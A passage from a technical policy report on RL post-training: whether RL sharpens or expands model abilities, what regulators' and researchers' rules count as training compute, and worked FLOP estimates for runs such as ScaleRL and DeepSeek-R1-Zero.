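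*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves. RL can commit the model to a wrong approach before any rollout finds the right one. Shen and colleagues saw something similar in chess. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes moved a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes made a wrong move more likely instead. But a move with 4% probability has about a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so promoting it doesn't prove that RL created a new ability.

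Bansal and colleagues attribute the sharpening to the order of the training stages. Pass@32 fell slightly when RL followed supervised fine-tuning, but rose along with pass@1 when they applied RL directly to the base model. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their maths experiments, and the base model still overtook the RL-trained one. That often took tens or hundreds of attempts, so a test that stops at 32 could miss the reversal.

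Researchers can read even a rise in pass@k as sharpening. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report that a 1-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% during RL, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They argue that the base model already had the knowledge, since it could solve nearly every problem, and they found almost no change in how the model internally represented reasoning mistakes. But with so few problems unsolved before RL, the test had little chance of showing a new ability.

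The evidence closest to commercial practice supports the view that RL can give a model new abilities. During Composer 2's RL training, both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose on held-out coding tasks. Cursor takes this as a sign that RL widened the range of correct solutions the model could reach. Yue and colleagues had named larger-scale RL and repeated interaction with an environment as possible ways past the limits they found, and Composer 2's training used both. However, Cursor published only a chart of one run and didn't track which problems became solvable.

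### Long tasks and combined skills

Part of the disagreement disappears for tasks with many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do, which lets it solve problems it could not solve before. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It would complete the task about 0.004% of the time (0.6²⁰), and would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once in 256 attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task about 12% of the time. RL has only sharpened steps the model could already do, but anyone who tested the whole task would see a new ability.

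Small experiments suggest that RL can improve a model's ability to combine skills only if earlier training included examples of combining them. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) pretrained models on two simple operations separately. The models scored 0% on tasks that combined the two, and training with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, didn't help. Once the pretraining data included even a few combined tasks, RL could build on them. *Select and Improve* (2026) found the same for fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on examples of two-part problems, RL extended the skill to problems with three to five parts, but without those examples it gave no improvement.

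Given that start, the extension can be large. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a model fine-tuned on three-step problems solved 4.8% of four-step problems, and RL on three-step problems raised this to 42.6%. Whether a model needs earlier examples isn't settled, since Yuan, Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL can teach a model to combine skills it has only learned separately.

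### What each view implies for a forecast

If RL only sharpens what the base model can already do, the base model's pass@k at a large k is a rough upper limit on its pass@1 after RL. An inspector with access to the base model could measure that limit before RL started. The RL compute figure would then help estimate how close the finished model came to the limit. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the limit was about 69% and the model reached 28%, so RL would still have had plenty of room to raise the score.

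Sharpening can be dangerous too. Someone who can't tell working instructions from faulty ones gets little from a model that is right once in 256 attempts, but a great deal from one that is right half the time. If users can easily recognise failed attempts and try again, as with some software exploits, the base model may already be a concern, and RL compute is a weaker indicator of the added risk.

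If RL adds abilities, tests of the base model don't give an upper limit on what the model can do after RL. A base model that fails a task in all 256 attempts could still succeed after a large RL run, so a forecaster would have to give more weight to the amount of RL and the tasks it covered. Pretraining compute would still matter, because RL seems to need some useful behaviour to start from.

For short problems with checkable answers, sharpening is the better default assumption. For long agent tasks, treating the base model's pass@k as a limit is risky, because modest improvements in each step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. The controlled experiments on both sides used small models and short RL runs, so they provide little guidance on RL that uses as much compute as a frontier model's pretraining.

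## Deciding which post-training compute to include

Two developers with identical RL runs can report very different amounts of RL compute. One might count only the operations that update the model, while the other also counts discarded rollouts, the reward model and an earlier failed run. Readers can compare the two figures only if both developers follow the same rule for what to count.

### What the existing rules count

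The most detailed official rules are in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). To decide whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a provider should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The annex lists items to include and exclude. For models that don't pose systemic risk, a narrower definition covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

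The official text of the guidelines is document C(2025) 5045, dated 18 July 2025. In late August 2026, the European Commission's website still listed only that version. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes no new counting rule, so those dates are probably a mistake.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and enforcement has begun. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The counting rules also matter to companies that modify someone else's model, because these companies take on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

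Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They aim to leave out work that a developer could reuse for a different model, such as preparing an ordinary dataset.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) make the broadest proposal, which is to count all the compute a developer uses on a project. They argue that developers could move compute into any activity that is exempt. They would make exceptions for resources that others have released openly and for work that only reduces risks to society. They also want developers to file an itemised report that justifies each estimate and exemption.

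The AI industry's proposal is narrower. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from May 2024, predates the first reasoning models and doesn't mention RL. It leaves out discarded versions of a model and treats models that never trained together as separate. It also proposes that a developer with several models built on one base report only the best of them in each six-month period. An inspector would then see one RL compute figure for models that may have used very different amounts.

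California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, counts RL compute toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The total covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. But the definition doesn't specify whether RL includes scoring, discarded rollouts or training a reward model.

The table applies three of these rules to an invented project. The project uses a value model, a second model that some RL algorithms train to predict how well an unfinished rollout will turn out.

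| Item | Example (10²³ FLOP) | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the model on rollouts | 3 | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating rollouts kept for training | 1 | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating rollouts later discarded | 1 | Count | Unclear | Count |
| Running a reward model | 1 | Count, by the general rule | Count | Count |
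| Training the reward model beforehand | 0.5 | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Training a value model during RL | 3 | Leave out | Probably count | Count |
| Generating private examples for fine-tuning | 0.5 | Count | Leave out if reusable | Count |
| Training a distillation teacher | 50 | Leave out | Leave out | Count, unless openly available |
| RL for specialist models merged into the final one | 6 | Count | Count | Count |
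| Failed runs | 2 | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Evaluations | 0.5 | Leave out | Leave out | Count, except safety tests |
| **Total** | | **12.5** | **14 or 15** | **68.5** |

The teacher accounts for most of the difference. If it were an open model from another developer, the highest total would fall from 68.5 to 18.5.

### Rollouts, kept and discarded

There is a very strong case for counting the compute used to generate the rollouts a developer keeps. The model learns from these rollouts in RL, and they suit one version of the model because they show what that version tends to get right and wrong. The main objection is that generating a rollout involves the same operations as answering a user, and nobody counts answering users as training.

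Erben and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero to show why that objection fails. The DeepMind program learned Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, and its neural network then trained on the result. Generating a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it about 10¹¹. Counting only the training step would have covered about 0.2% of the compute. The generated positions would also have been much less useful for training a different model, so Erben and colleagues count the whole search.

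The imbalance is much smaller for language models. Generating a token takes roughly a third as many operations as training on it, so a developer who trains on every rollout spends most of the operations on training. If the developer discards two of every three rollouts, generation and training take about the same number of operations.

A developer might discard rollouts because, for example, all 16 attempts at a problem failed or it wants to train on only the best few. The discarded rollouts don't change the model, but generating them lets the developer choose better training data. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate discarded samples for this reason. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it needed all 100 to find those 10. The Commission's annex doesn't mention rollouts by name, but they are privately generated training data, so the rule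 seems to cover them.

Erben and colleagues give mixed guidance on whether to count discarded rollouts. A discarded rollout depends on the model's current state, which suggests counting it, but their annex lets developers leave out any output that never enters a training calculation. AlphaGo Zero is a good precedent for counting, since its search examined many continuations that never became training examples.

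Counting discarded rollouts is better than leaving them out, even though a developer with a wasteful filter will report more compute than a careful one for the same gain in capability. If they were left out, a developer could generate a thousand attempts at each problem, train on one and report almost none of the compute used to find it. An inspector would also have to work out which rollouts were used in training, because some training software processes rollouts with an advantage of zero and some drops them first.

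### Reward models and value models

Running a reward model contributes directly to capability because training needs its scores to distinguish good rollouts from bad ones. The scores apply only to the current model's rollouts, so this compute meets the test that Erben and colleagues propose. The Commission's annex doesn't mention reward models, but its general rule also suggests including them. Leaving this compute out would matter more as developers replace simple answer-checking programs with large language models that grade each rollout.

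A developer that pays another company to run the grader may not know how much compute the grader used. In that case, Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate, such as one based on the price and the market cost of compute.

Whether to count reward model training is harder to decide. A reward model that has learned to recognise a good proof can pass some of that knowledge to the final model, so its training also contributes to the final model's capability. But a developer can use the same reward model for several releases, and reward models often start from a large pretrained model. Counting all the compute used to build one could add a second pretraining run to the declaration. Erben and colleagues also point out that nobody can reliably convert the compute used for a helper model into an amount of capability in the main model.

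The Commission's exclusion is therefore reasonable for an existing reward model that stays fixed during RL. It is harder to justify when the developer trains a reward model specifically for the model being reported, because the developer knows how much compute that training used and the training has no other purpose. Erben and colleagues count the compute used to both train and run a helper model when it and the main model improve each other during training.

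Their reasoning also supports counting a value model. It learns from the current model's rollouts, and its predictions help determine how much credit each token gets. It is often as large as the main model, so updating it can take about as many operations as updating the main model. It has little use after training.

The Commission excludes value-model training from the compute count but includes the extra rollouts a developer can generate instead. Both give the developer a baseline for judging a rollout, either the value model's prediction or the group's average. The exclusion applies even when the value model and the main model are the same network. Training the value model then changes the main model's parameters, so it should count under the guidelines. A declaration would be more consistent if it included value-model training in RL compute.

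### Fine-tuning examples and distillation teachers

Developers often use another model to write the reasoning examples for fine-tuning, and these examples affect how much RL later improves the model. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the examples if they are private, but not if they are publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data.

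This rule creates a loophole, because a developer could lower its declared total by publishing its examples, without changing the model. For open resources in general, Casper and colleagues suggest closing the loophole by still counting anything the same developer released within, say, six months before the project began.

Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate examples that a developer could reuse for other models. They don't want a company that generates its own data to appear to have used more compute than one that bought the same data. The concern is fair, but they acknowledge that Recital 111 of the AI Act expressly lists synthetic data generation, so the Commission's approach is safer for an EU declaration.

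In distillation, a teacher model writes the training examples, and its own training can take far more compute than everything else. The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 showed that a student can gain more from a teacher than from its own large-scale RL. Casper and colleagues point out that when DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million to develop V3, it left out the cost of training R1, whose outputs V3 learned from. They think exemptions like this encourage developers to move compute into the teacher.

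Still, adding the teacher's compute to the student's total causes problems. R1 started from V3's pretrained base, so adding R1's entire training to V3's would count the same pretraining twice. A developer who uses another company's closed model as a teacher can only guess at its training compute. The sum would also make a small model that took 10²³ FLOP to train, with a teacher that took 10²⁶, look like a frontier model even if it had learned only some of the teacher's skills.

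The Commission counts the private samples a teacher generates but not the teacher's training. Erben and colleagues leave out reusable text but count running a teacher to supply "soft labels" (its probabilities for each possible next token). A forecaster can use the Commission's total only if the declaration also identifies the teacher. Otherwise, a distilled model looks like one that reached the same scores with very little compute.

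### Specialist models

Some developers train several specialist models from one base model and combine them. If the developers merge the weights, the European Commission counts the training compute behind every specialist. Erben and colleagues do too, but they count the shared base model only once.

For a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models, Erben and colleagues count only the constituent that used the most compute. Ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵, because combining them doesn't produce ten times the capability. The Commission's rule would count them as 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues admit that their rule could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they know of no evidence that this is happening.

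DeepSeek trained V3.2 on the outputs of six specialist models instead of merging their weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, that makes the specialists distillation teachers, so their training compute doesn't count. If DeepSeek had merged the weights, the compute for all six RL runs would have counted. In the invented project, switching from merging to distillation would cut the Commission's total from 12.5 × 10²³ FLOP to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, plus the small amount of compute needed to generate the examples.

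The specialists' RL compute belongs in the final model's RL total, however the developer passes on their skills. The usual reasons for leaving out a teacher's compute don't apply, because the developer knows how much compute the specialists used and trained them to improve this one model.

### Failed runs and experiments

A failed run can still contribute to the final model. Suppose an RL run becomes unstable after 6,000 steps, and the developer resumes training from the weights saved at step 5,000. The first 5,000 steps are part of the model's training and should count. The developer learned something from the other 1,000 steps, but they had no effect on the final weights.

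The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model only through lessons people have learned. The Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues also leave out discarded branches. Casper and colleagues disagree with excluding those branches, partly because some developers train several versions and release whichever performs best. This practice is a difficult case for the Commission's rule, which counts discarded samples but probably not discarded runs, even though picking the best of five RL runs is much like picking the best 10 of 100 samples.

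Final runs take a minority of research and development (R&D) compute spending not only at OpenAI but also at two smaller companies that Denain and Wu studied:

| Company | Total R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The OpenAI figures are for 2024. The figures for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax cover slightly later periods and come from the R&D spending they disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The shares are rough estimates, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if the final runs of its video models are excluded.

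A declaration that leaves out experiments could therefore cover as little as a tenth of a developer's spending on R&D compute, and probably covers no more than about a quarter. It may cover a larger share of the operations, because research tends to use chips less efficiently than a final run does. The rest of the spending also includes synthetic data generation, some of which the Commission would count.

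Leaving out experiments is still better for predicting what a particular model can do. A competitor who already knows which recipe works could skip most of them and train an equally capable model. Including them would make the original model's compute figure several times larger than the copy's. The developer would also have to divide the compute used for shared research among all the models that benefited from it. The R&D total is more useful to an inspector estimating how quickly a company or state could develop its next model.

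The exclusion for experiments needs a strict boundary, because a developer that spends heavily on research could easily relabel part of a real training run as an experiment. A run should count if its weights or outputs end up in the released model, whatever the developer called it.

### Evaluations and safety training

Evaluations don't normally add capability, although they help a developer choose which version to release. They can take a noticeable amount of compute. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, 100 training steps generated 76,800 rollouts, and the evaluation that followed generated another 16,000.

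Casper and colleagues would count evaluations in general but exempt tests for risks to society, so that developers aren't discouraged from running them. The Commission's simpler rule exempts all purely diagnostic work. This suits a declaration that includes a series of test scores from the RL run, because it doesn't penalise developers for testing more often. The exemption has to end when the scores feed back into training, because the evaluation is then part of the reward.

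Casper and colleagues would also exempt training that only reduces risk, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can justify this to an auditor. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from work on capabilities and can make a model more capable. For example, RL that teaches a model to follow safety rules might also teach it to follow other instructions more reliably. Such RL also updates the model's parameters, so the Commission would count it.

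### The 20% allowance

Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out operations that together make up less than 20% of total training compute, so that they don't have to track minor ones. Developers would only have to certify that the untracked operations stayed below that limit, though the regulator could still ask for any of them.

This allowance makes no exception for RL and can cover all of a model's RL compute. If a developer tracks everything else, it can omit RL that uses less than 25% of pretraining compute, because that is less than 20% of the total. Epoch AI estimates that RL for DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% of pretraining compute, which is about 17% of the total. A developer could therefore leave out an RL stage like the one that more than quadrupled R1-Zero's AIME score.

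Omitting RL compute could also change a model's legal status. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁴ for RL. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, just above the EU threshold, and RL makes up 19% of it. If the developer doesn't track the RL compute, it declares only 8.5 × 10²⁴ and the model falls below the threshold.

Erben and colleagues chose 20% because it is slightly more than the uncertainty that remains when a developer averages two standard estimates of the same training run. They also note that compute thresholds usually differ by factors of ten. This reasoning works for a single total that only needs to be roughly right, but much less well for RL, where a small share of the compute can produce a large gain. They recognise this problem when discussing preference tuning, and say regulators could demand the figure for a technique that matters to risk. But a regulator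 may not know there is anything to ask for. Erben and colleagues also say they lack the technical detail to give definitive guidance on RL for reasoning.

The Commission's guidelines contain no such allowance, but under them a provider may report an estimate that it believes is accurate to within 30%. In the example, the true total is only 24% above the figure without RL. The guidelines don't permit a provider to knowingly leave out RL, but an inspector who checked only whether the total was within the margin wouldn't notice that RL was missing.

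The Frontier Model Forum sets its limit at 5% and intends it for approximations such as ignoring minor operations inside the network. Even that limit would let a developer leave out the RL of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which used less than 1% as much compute as its base model's pretraining. A safer rule would apply the 5% limit to each stage separately. A developer could then ignore small items that together made up less than 5% of RL compute, but would still have to report the RL stage itself, however small.

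## Counting the operations in an RL run

A developer that has decided what to count can calculate RL compute in two ways. It can multiply the number of tokens by the operations per token, or it can work from the number of chips, their running time and their speed. Erben and colleagues call these the parameter-based and hardware-based approaches. The two estimates of RL compute can differ by a factor of ten or more, usually because someone has guessed how busy the chips were or how many rollouts each step contained.

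### Operations per token

RL combines the two parts of the pretraining rule (2 operations per active parameter to run the model, 4 to work out the changes) in different proportions, because it runs the model on many tokens more than once and never trains on some of them. For a model with N active parameters:

- Generating a token takes about 2N operations.
- Each extra scoring pass takes another 2N per token, because the model runs again on text that already exists.
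- A verifier with V active parameters takes 2V for each token it reads.
- Training takes 6N for each token the developer keeps.

Extra scoring passes have two common purposes. Training compares the current model's probability for each token with that of the old model, the version that generated the rollout. Many developers recalculate the old model's probabilities with the training software because the generating software rounds numbers differently. Some also run a reference model, a frozen earlier copy used to keep the current model from drifting too far. DeepSeek replaced the reference model for R1-Zero every 400 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

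Training still takes 6N, not 4N, even though the generators have already run the model on every token. The generating software doesn't keep the intermediate results that training needs, so the trainers have to run the model again.

If the verifier reads every generated token, and the scoring passes cover only the tokens kept for training, the total is

RL FLOP ≈ 2N × G + 2V × G + 2N × P × K + 6N × K

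where G is the number of tokens generated, K is the number kept for training, and P is the number of extra scoring passes. When a simple program checks the answers, V is zero.

Shen and colleagues use a special case of this formula for their chess models. They kept every rollout, ran one reference model and checked moves with a program, so each token took 2N + 2N + 6N = 10N operations. Without the reference model it would have taken 8N. Wilhelm and Kao count the verifier's operations in the same way, by adding its parameters to the model's for each rollout token.

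The verifier can use as much compute as generation. DeepSeek built R1's reward model for helpfulness on the same architecture as R1, so scoring a token took about as many operations as writing it. A language model that writes out its reasoning before grading takes more operations because it writes tokens as well as reading them, and the developer has to count both.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes 6 × 40 billion × 20 trillion = 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

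During RL, the model generates 5 trillion tokens. A 10-billion-parameter verifier processes all of them, and the developer discards 2 trillion. The old model makes one scoring pass over the remaining 3 trillion, and the developer trains on them once.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Share of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 2 × 40 billion × 5 trillion | 4.0 × 10²³ | 27% |
| Running the verifier | 2 × 10 billion × 5 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 7% |
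| Old-model scoring pass | 2 × 40 billion × 3 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 16% |
| Training on kept tokens | 6 × 40 billion × 3 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 49% |
| **Total** | | **1.46 × 10²⁴** | |

RL therefore uses 30% as much compute as pretraining. A developer that counted only the operations for training on kept tokens would report 15%. That figure would look right to a reader because it comes from the familiar 6 × N × D rule and a correct token count.

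Another shortcut is to apply the 6 × N × D rule to every generated token, as Epoch AI did for Phi-4-reasoning. Here it would give 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 25% of pretraining. That is closer to the full count only because two errors partly cancel. The shortcut counts training on 2 trillion tokens that the developer discarded, and it omits generation, the verifier and the old model.

The result depends heavily on how many tokens the developer discards. If it had kept all 5 trillion, RL would have taken 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 44% of pretraining. A verifier as large as the model would have raised the original 30% to 37%.

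### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is usually attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more operations per token as the text gets longer, but the 2N rule counts the same number for every token. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that attention takes as many operations as the rest of the model at about 50,000 earlier tokens for Llama 3 70B, and at about 5,000 for DeepSeek-V3, whose design saves memory but requires extra arithmetic during generation.

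The average token in a 10,000-token rollout has about 5,000 tokens before it. Attention would therefore add about 10% to generation compute for a model like Llama 3 70B, but would double it for one like DeepSeek-V3. In the worked example, doubling generation compute would raise RL compute from 30% to 39% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek-V3 avoids most of this increase during training, when the software can calculate attention with fewer operations. For agents whose rollouts run to 100,000 tokens, the simple rule would miss about half the operations even for a model like Llama 3 70B.

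Prompts matter much less for mathematics than for agents. DeepSeek's maths prompts averaged 122 tokens, while the rollouts were thousands of tokens long. Shen and colleagues include the prompt in the length of every rollout, which is the safe choice, although generation software can often process a shared prompt once for the whole group. A coding agent may read 50,000 tokens of files and test results and write only 5,000. Counting only the generated tokens would miss most of the computation, because the model has to process all of that text during generation and usually again during training, even if it isn't trained to reproduce it.

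Some algorithms also train on the same rollouts several times, and each extra pass adds 6N FLOPs per token. A second pass in the worked example would raise RL compute from 30% to 45% of pretraining compute. DeepSeek made only one pass for R1-Zero.

Several smaller items can push the true number up or down:

- To speed up generation, DeepSeek used a small added component to guess several tokens ahead, which the main model then checked. Wrong guesses use operations but never appear in the token count.
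- Trainers often delete intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. This can raise the operations performed in training from 6N to about 8N per token, but the usual convention leaves the repeated work out.
- Some developers update only a small set of added parameters. Wilhelm and Kao still charge at least 85% of the full cost of an update in that case, because the calculation has to pass through the whole model.

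Code execution and web search run mostly on CPUs, and the formula counts no FLOP for them. DeepSeek's answer-checking software, which included a code executor, used no GPU memory but was slow, so DeepSeek ran it in parallel with other work to hide the delay. If GPUs sit idle while such tools run, GPU-hours rise but the FLOP count stays the same.

These calculations need token counts, which the developer should have after a run because the software handles every token. Before a run, the developer can only estimate them, because rollouts change length as the model learns. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng et al.) measures compute in rollouts for this reason. If rollouts in the worked example were twice as long as planned, with everything else the same, RL compute would be 61% of pretraining compute instead of 30%. A developer giving advance notification should therefore state the rollout length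 it assumed, and replace the estimate once the run is over.

### Counting from the hardware

The hardware-based approach uses

FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer says a chip can perform, and utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves. A developer can usually document the first three quantities with bills and specifications. Utilisation is harder to document, especially for RL.

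Generation uses chips poorly because it produces one token at a time. For each new token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and performs only two operations with each. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, but it can read only about 3.4 × 10¹² bytes per second, or 1.7 × 10¹² 16-bit weights. To reach its peak speed, it must apply each weight it reads to about 300 rollouts at once, and with 30 rollouts it can reach at most about 10% of that speed.

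Developers can't always generate more rollouts at once. Each rollout needs its own memory for the text so far, and long rollouts need a lot. Rollouts also finish at different times, so eventually only a few long ones are still running, leaving much of the chips' capacity unused. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token also uses only some of the weights. Each specialised block of weights in DeepSeek-V3 handles about 1 token in 32, so keeping every block busy requires far more rollouts in progress.

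Training has these problems to a lesser degree because the rollouts are already complete, so the chip can apply each weight to thousands of tokens at once, as in pretraining. The same is true of a verifier that only reads finished rollouts.

In their standard arrangement, Khatri and colleagues used 64 GPUs to generate rollouts and 16 to train, for a total of 80. If every rollout is used for training, training takes three times as many operations as generation (6N against 2N). Training also has a quarter as many GPUs, so each training GPU performs about 12 times as many operations per hour as each generating GPU.

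Here is the worked example again, with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The utilisation figures are assumptions:

| Work | FLOP | Utilisation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 4.4 million |
| RL: generation | 4.0 × 10²³ | 5% | 2.2 million |
| RL: verifier, old model and training | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 1.0 million |
| **All RL** | **1.46 × 10²⁴** | **13%** | **3.2 million** |

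RL now uses 72% as many GPU-hours as pretraining but still only 30% as many FLOP. Generation accounts for 27% of the RL FLOP and 69% of the RL GPU-hours. Both sets of figures are correct, but only the FLOP figure can be compared with a legal threshold.

Converting GPU-hours into FLOP with a utilisation figure from pretraining can overstate RL compute. Applying 30% utilisation to all 3.2 million RL GPU-hours would give 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the true amount.

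Epoch AI's estimate for Llama-Nemotron Ultra has this weakness. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours of RL, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, which gives 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI warned that utilisation might differ in RL. At the 5% to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, the run would have taken between 2.5 × 10²² and 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Nvidia used both, generating rollouts in 8-bit and updating the model in 16-bit. A utilisation figure can't be interpreted unless the developer also says which peak speed it used.

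### A test on the longest ScaleRL run

Khatri and colleagues reported enough about their 100,000 GPU-hour run to try both methods. The model had 8 billion parameters, and the run lasted 7,400 steps with a batch size of 2,048, which makes 15.2 million rollouts. Each rollout could contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. If every rollout had reached that limit, the run would have generated about 217 billion tokens.

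The recipe had no reference model, took the old model's probabilities directly from the generators, and checked answers with a program. The formula therefore gives 8N per token:

8 × 8 billion × 217 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10²² FLOP

This is close to a maximum. Most rollouts presumably stopped before the length limit, and the trainers skipped problems on which every rollout got the same score. If the average rollout was half the maximum length, the total would be about 7 × 10²¹. Prompts, which were limited to 2,048 tokens, could add at most about 14% to the maximum.

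The GPUs were Nvidia GB200s, which can each perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. In 100,000 hours at peak speed, they would have performed 9 × 10²³ operations. The token count implies a utilisation of no more than about 1.5%. Assuming 30% would have given 2.7 × 10²³ operations, about 19 times too many. Even 5%, the bottom of the usual range for RL, would have given three times too many.

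The figure could be this low because an 8-billion-parameter model is small for chips this powerful, four fifths of the GPUs in the standard arrangement only generated text, and the GPU-hours may include waiting, evaluations and restarts that the formula doesn't cover. A figure this low also means that converting this run's GPU-hours into FLOP is unreliable without the token count.

The token count is also uncertain because "batch size" is ambiguous. The paper counts its standard batch of 768 in rollouts, but one passage describes the large batch as 2,048 *prompts*. At 16 rollouts per prompt, each step would have had 32,768 rollouts, and the maximum would rise to 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Utilisation would then be as high as 25%, which is also possible, so the hardware check can't determine which meaning is correct.

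Other details in the paper point strongly to 2,048 rollouts. Khatri and colleagues describe their larger batches as 2.5 times the usual size, which roughly fits an increase from 768 to 2,048. With 2,048 prompts per step, the model would also have gone through the roughly 52,000 training problems about 290 times, compared with 18 times with 2,048 rollouts. Still, one ambiguous word could change the answer 16-fold, and developers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the total number of tokens.

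### Two figures for DeepSeek-R1

Published estimates of the RL compute behind DeepSeek-R1 differ by a factor of five. Khatri and colleagues write that R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, "3.75% of its pre-training compute". Epoch AI estimated about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 20% of pretraining. The difference in units explains very little of this gap, and Epoch AI's 20% is much too high.

The 3.75% is a share of GPU-hours. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 2.66 million H800-hours, and 100,000 divided by 2.66 million is 3.76%. The share of FLOP would be the same only if chip utilization were the same in RL as in pretraining.

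The 20% comes from a token count that Epoch AI made shortly after R1's release in January 2025. The paper didn't yet give the number of questions per step or the number of rollouts per question, so Epoch AI used values from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them the biggest uncertainty in its calculation. A later version of the paper gives the real values:

| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's assumption | DeepSeek's later figures |
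|---|---|---|
| Training steps | About 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Rollouts per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Total rollouts | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Rollout length | About 4,000 tokens on average | Limit of 32,768 tokens, then 65,536 after step 8,200 |
| Total tokens | About 2 trillion | At most 0.21 trillion |

Epoch AI assumed 128 times too many rollouts per step but too few steps, so its total number of rollouts was about 98 times too high. Even if every rollout had reached its length limit, the run would have generated only about a tenth of the tokens in the estimate.

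The hardware figures lead to the same conclusion without any token count. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI put the peak speed of an H800 at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the most the chips could have performed is

512 × 198 × 3,600 × 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The estimate of 6.1 × 10²³ is higher than that, so the chips would have had to run at 111% of their peak speed. If they were a faster version of the H800, with a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, they would still have had to run at 84% of peak. Epoch AI itself calculated that DeepSeek reached only 23% of peak when it pretrained V3, and RL normally achieves a lower percentage.

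A better estimate needs an average rollout length. Epoch AI read about 4,000 tokens off a graph for the first 8,000 steps, with lengths reaching about 8,000 by the end. Rollouts then got much longer when DeepSeek raised the limit. Taking 8,000 as the average for the entire run gives about 43 billion tokens. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and each token takes roughly 4N to generate (doubled because of attention), 2N for the reference model and 6N for training:

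12 × 37 billion × 43 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 0.6% of V3's pretraining compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An average of 4,000 tokens would give 0.3%, and an average of 20,000, which is probably too long, would give less than 2% even with the extra attention compute. So R1-Zero's RL took around 4% of pretraining in GPU-hours and probably between 0.3% and 2% in FLOP.

These estimates imply that the chips ran at about 3.5% of their 8-bit peak, which is low but within the 1% to 10% range that Denain and Wu give in their appendix. Epoch AI had calculated that RL could match pretraining in GPU-hours only if utilisation fell to around 5%, which it thought unrealistic. Utilisation apparently did fall that far, but RL still took far fewer GPU-hours than pretraining because it needed far fewer operations than Epoch AI thought.

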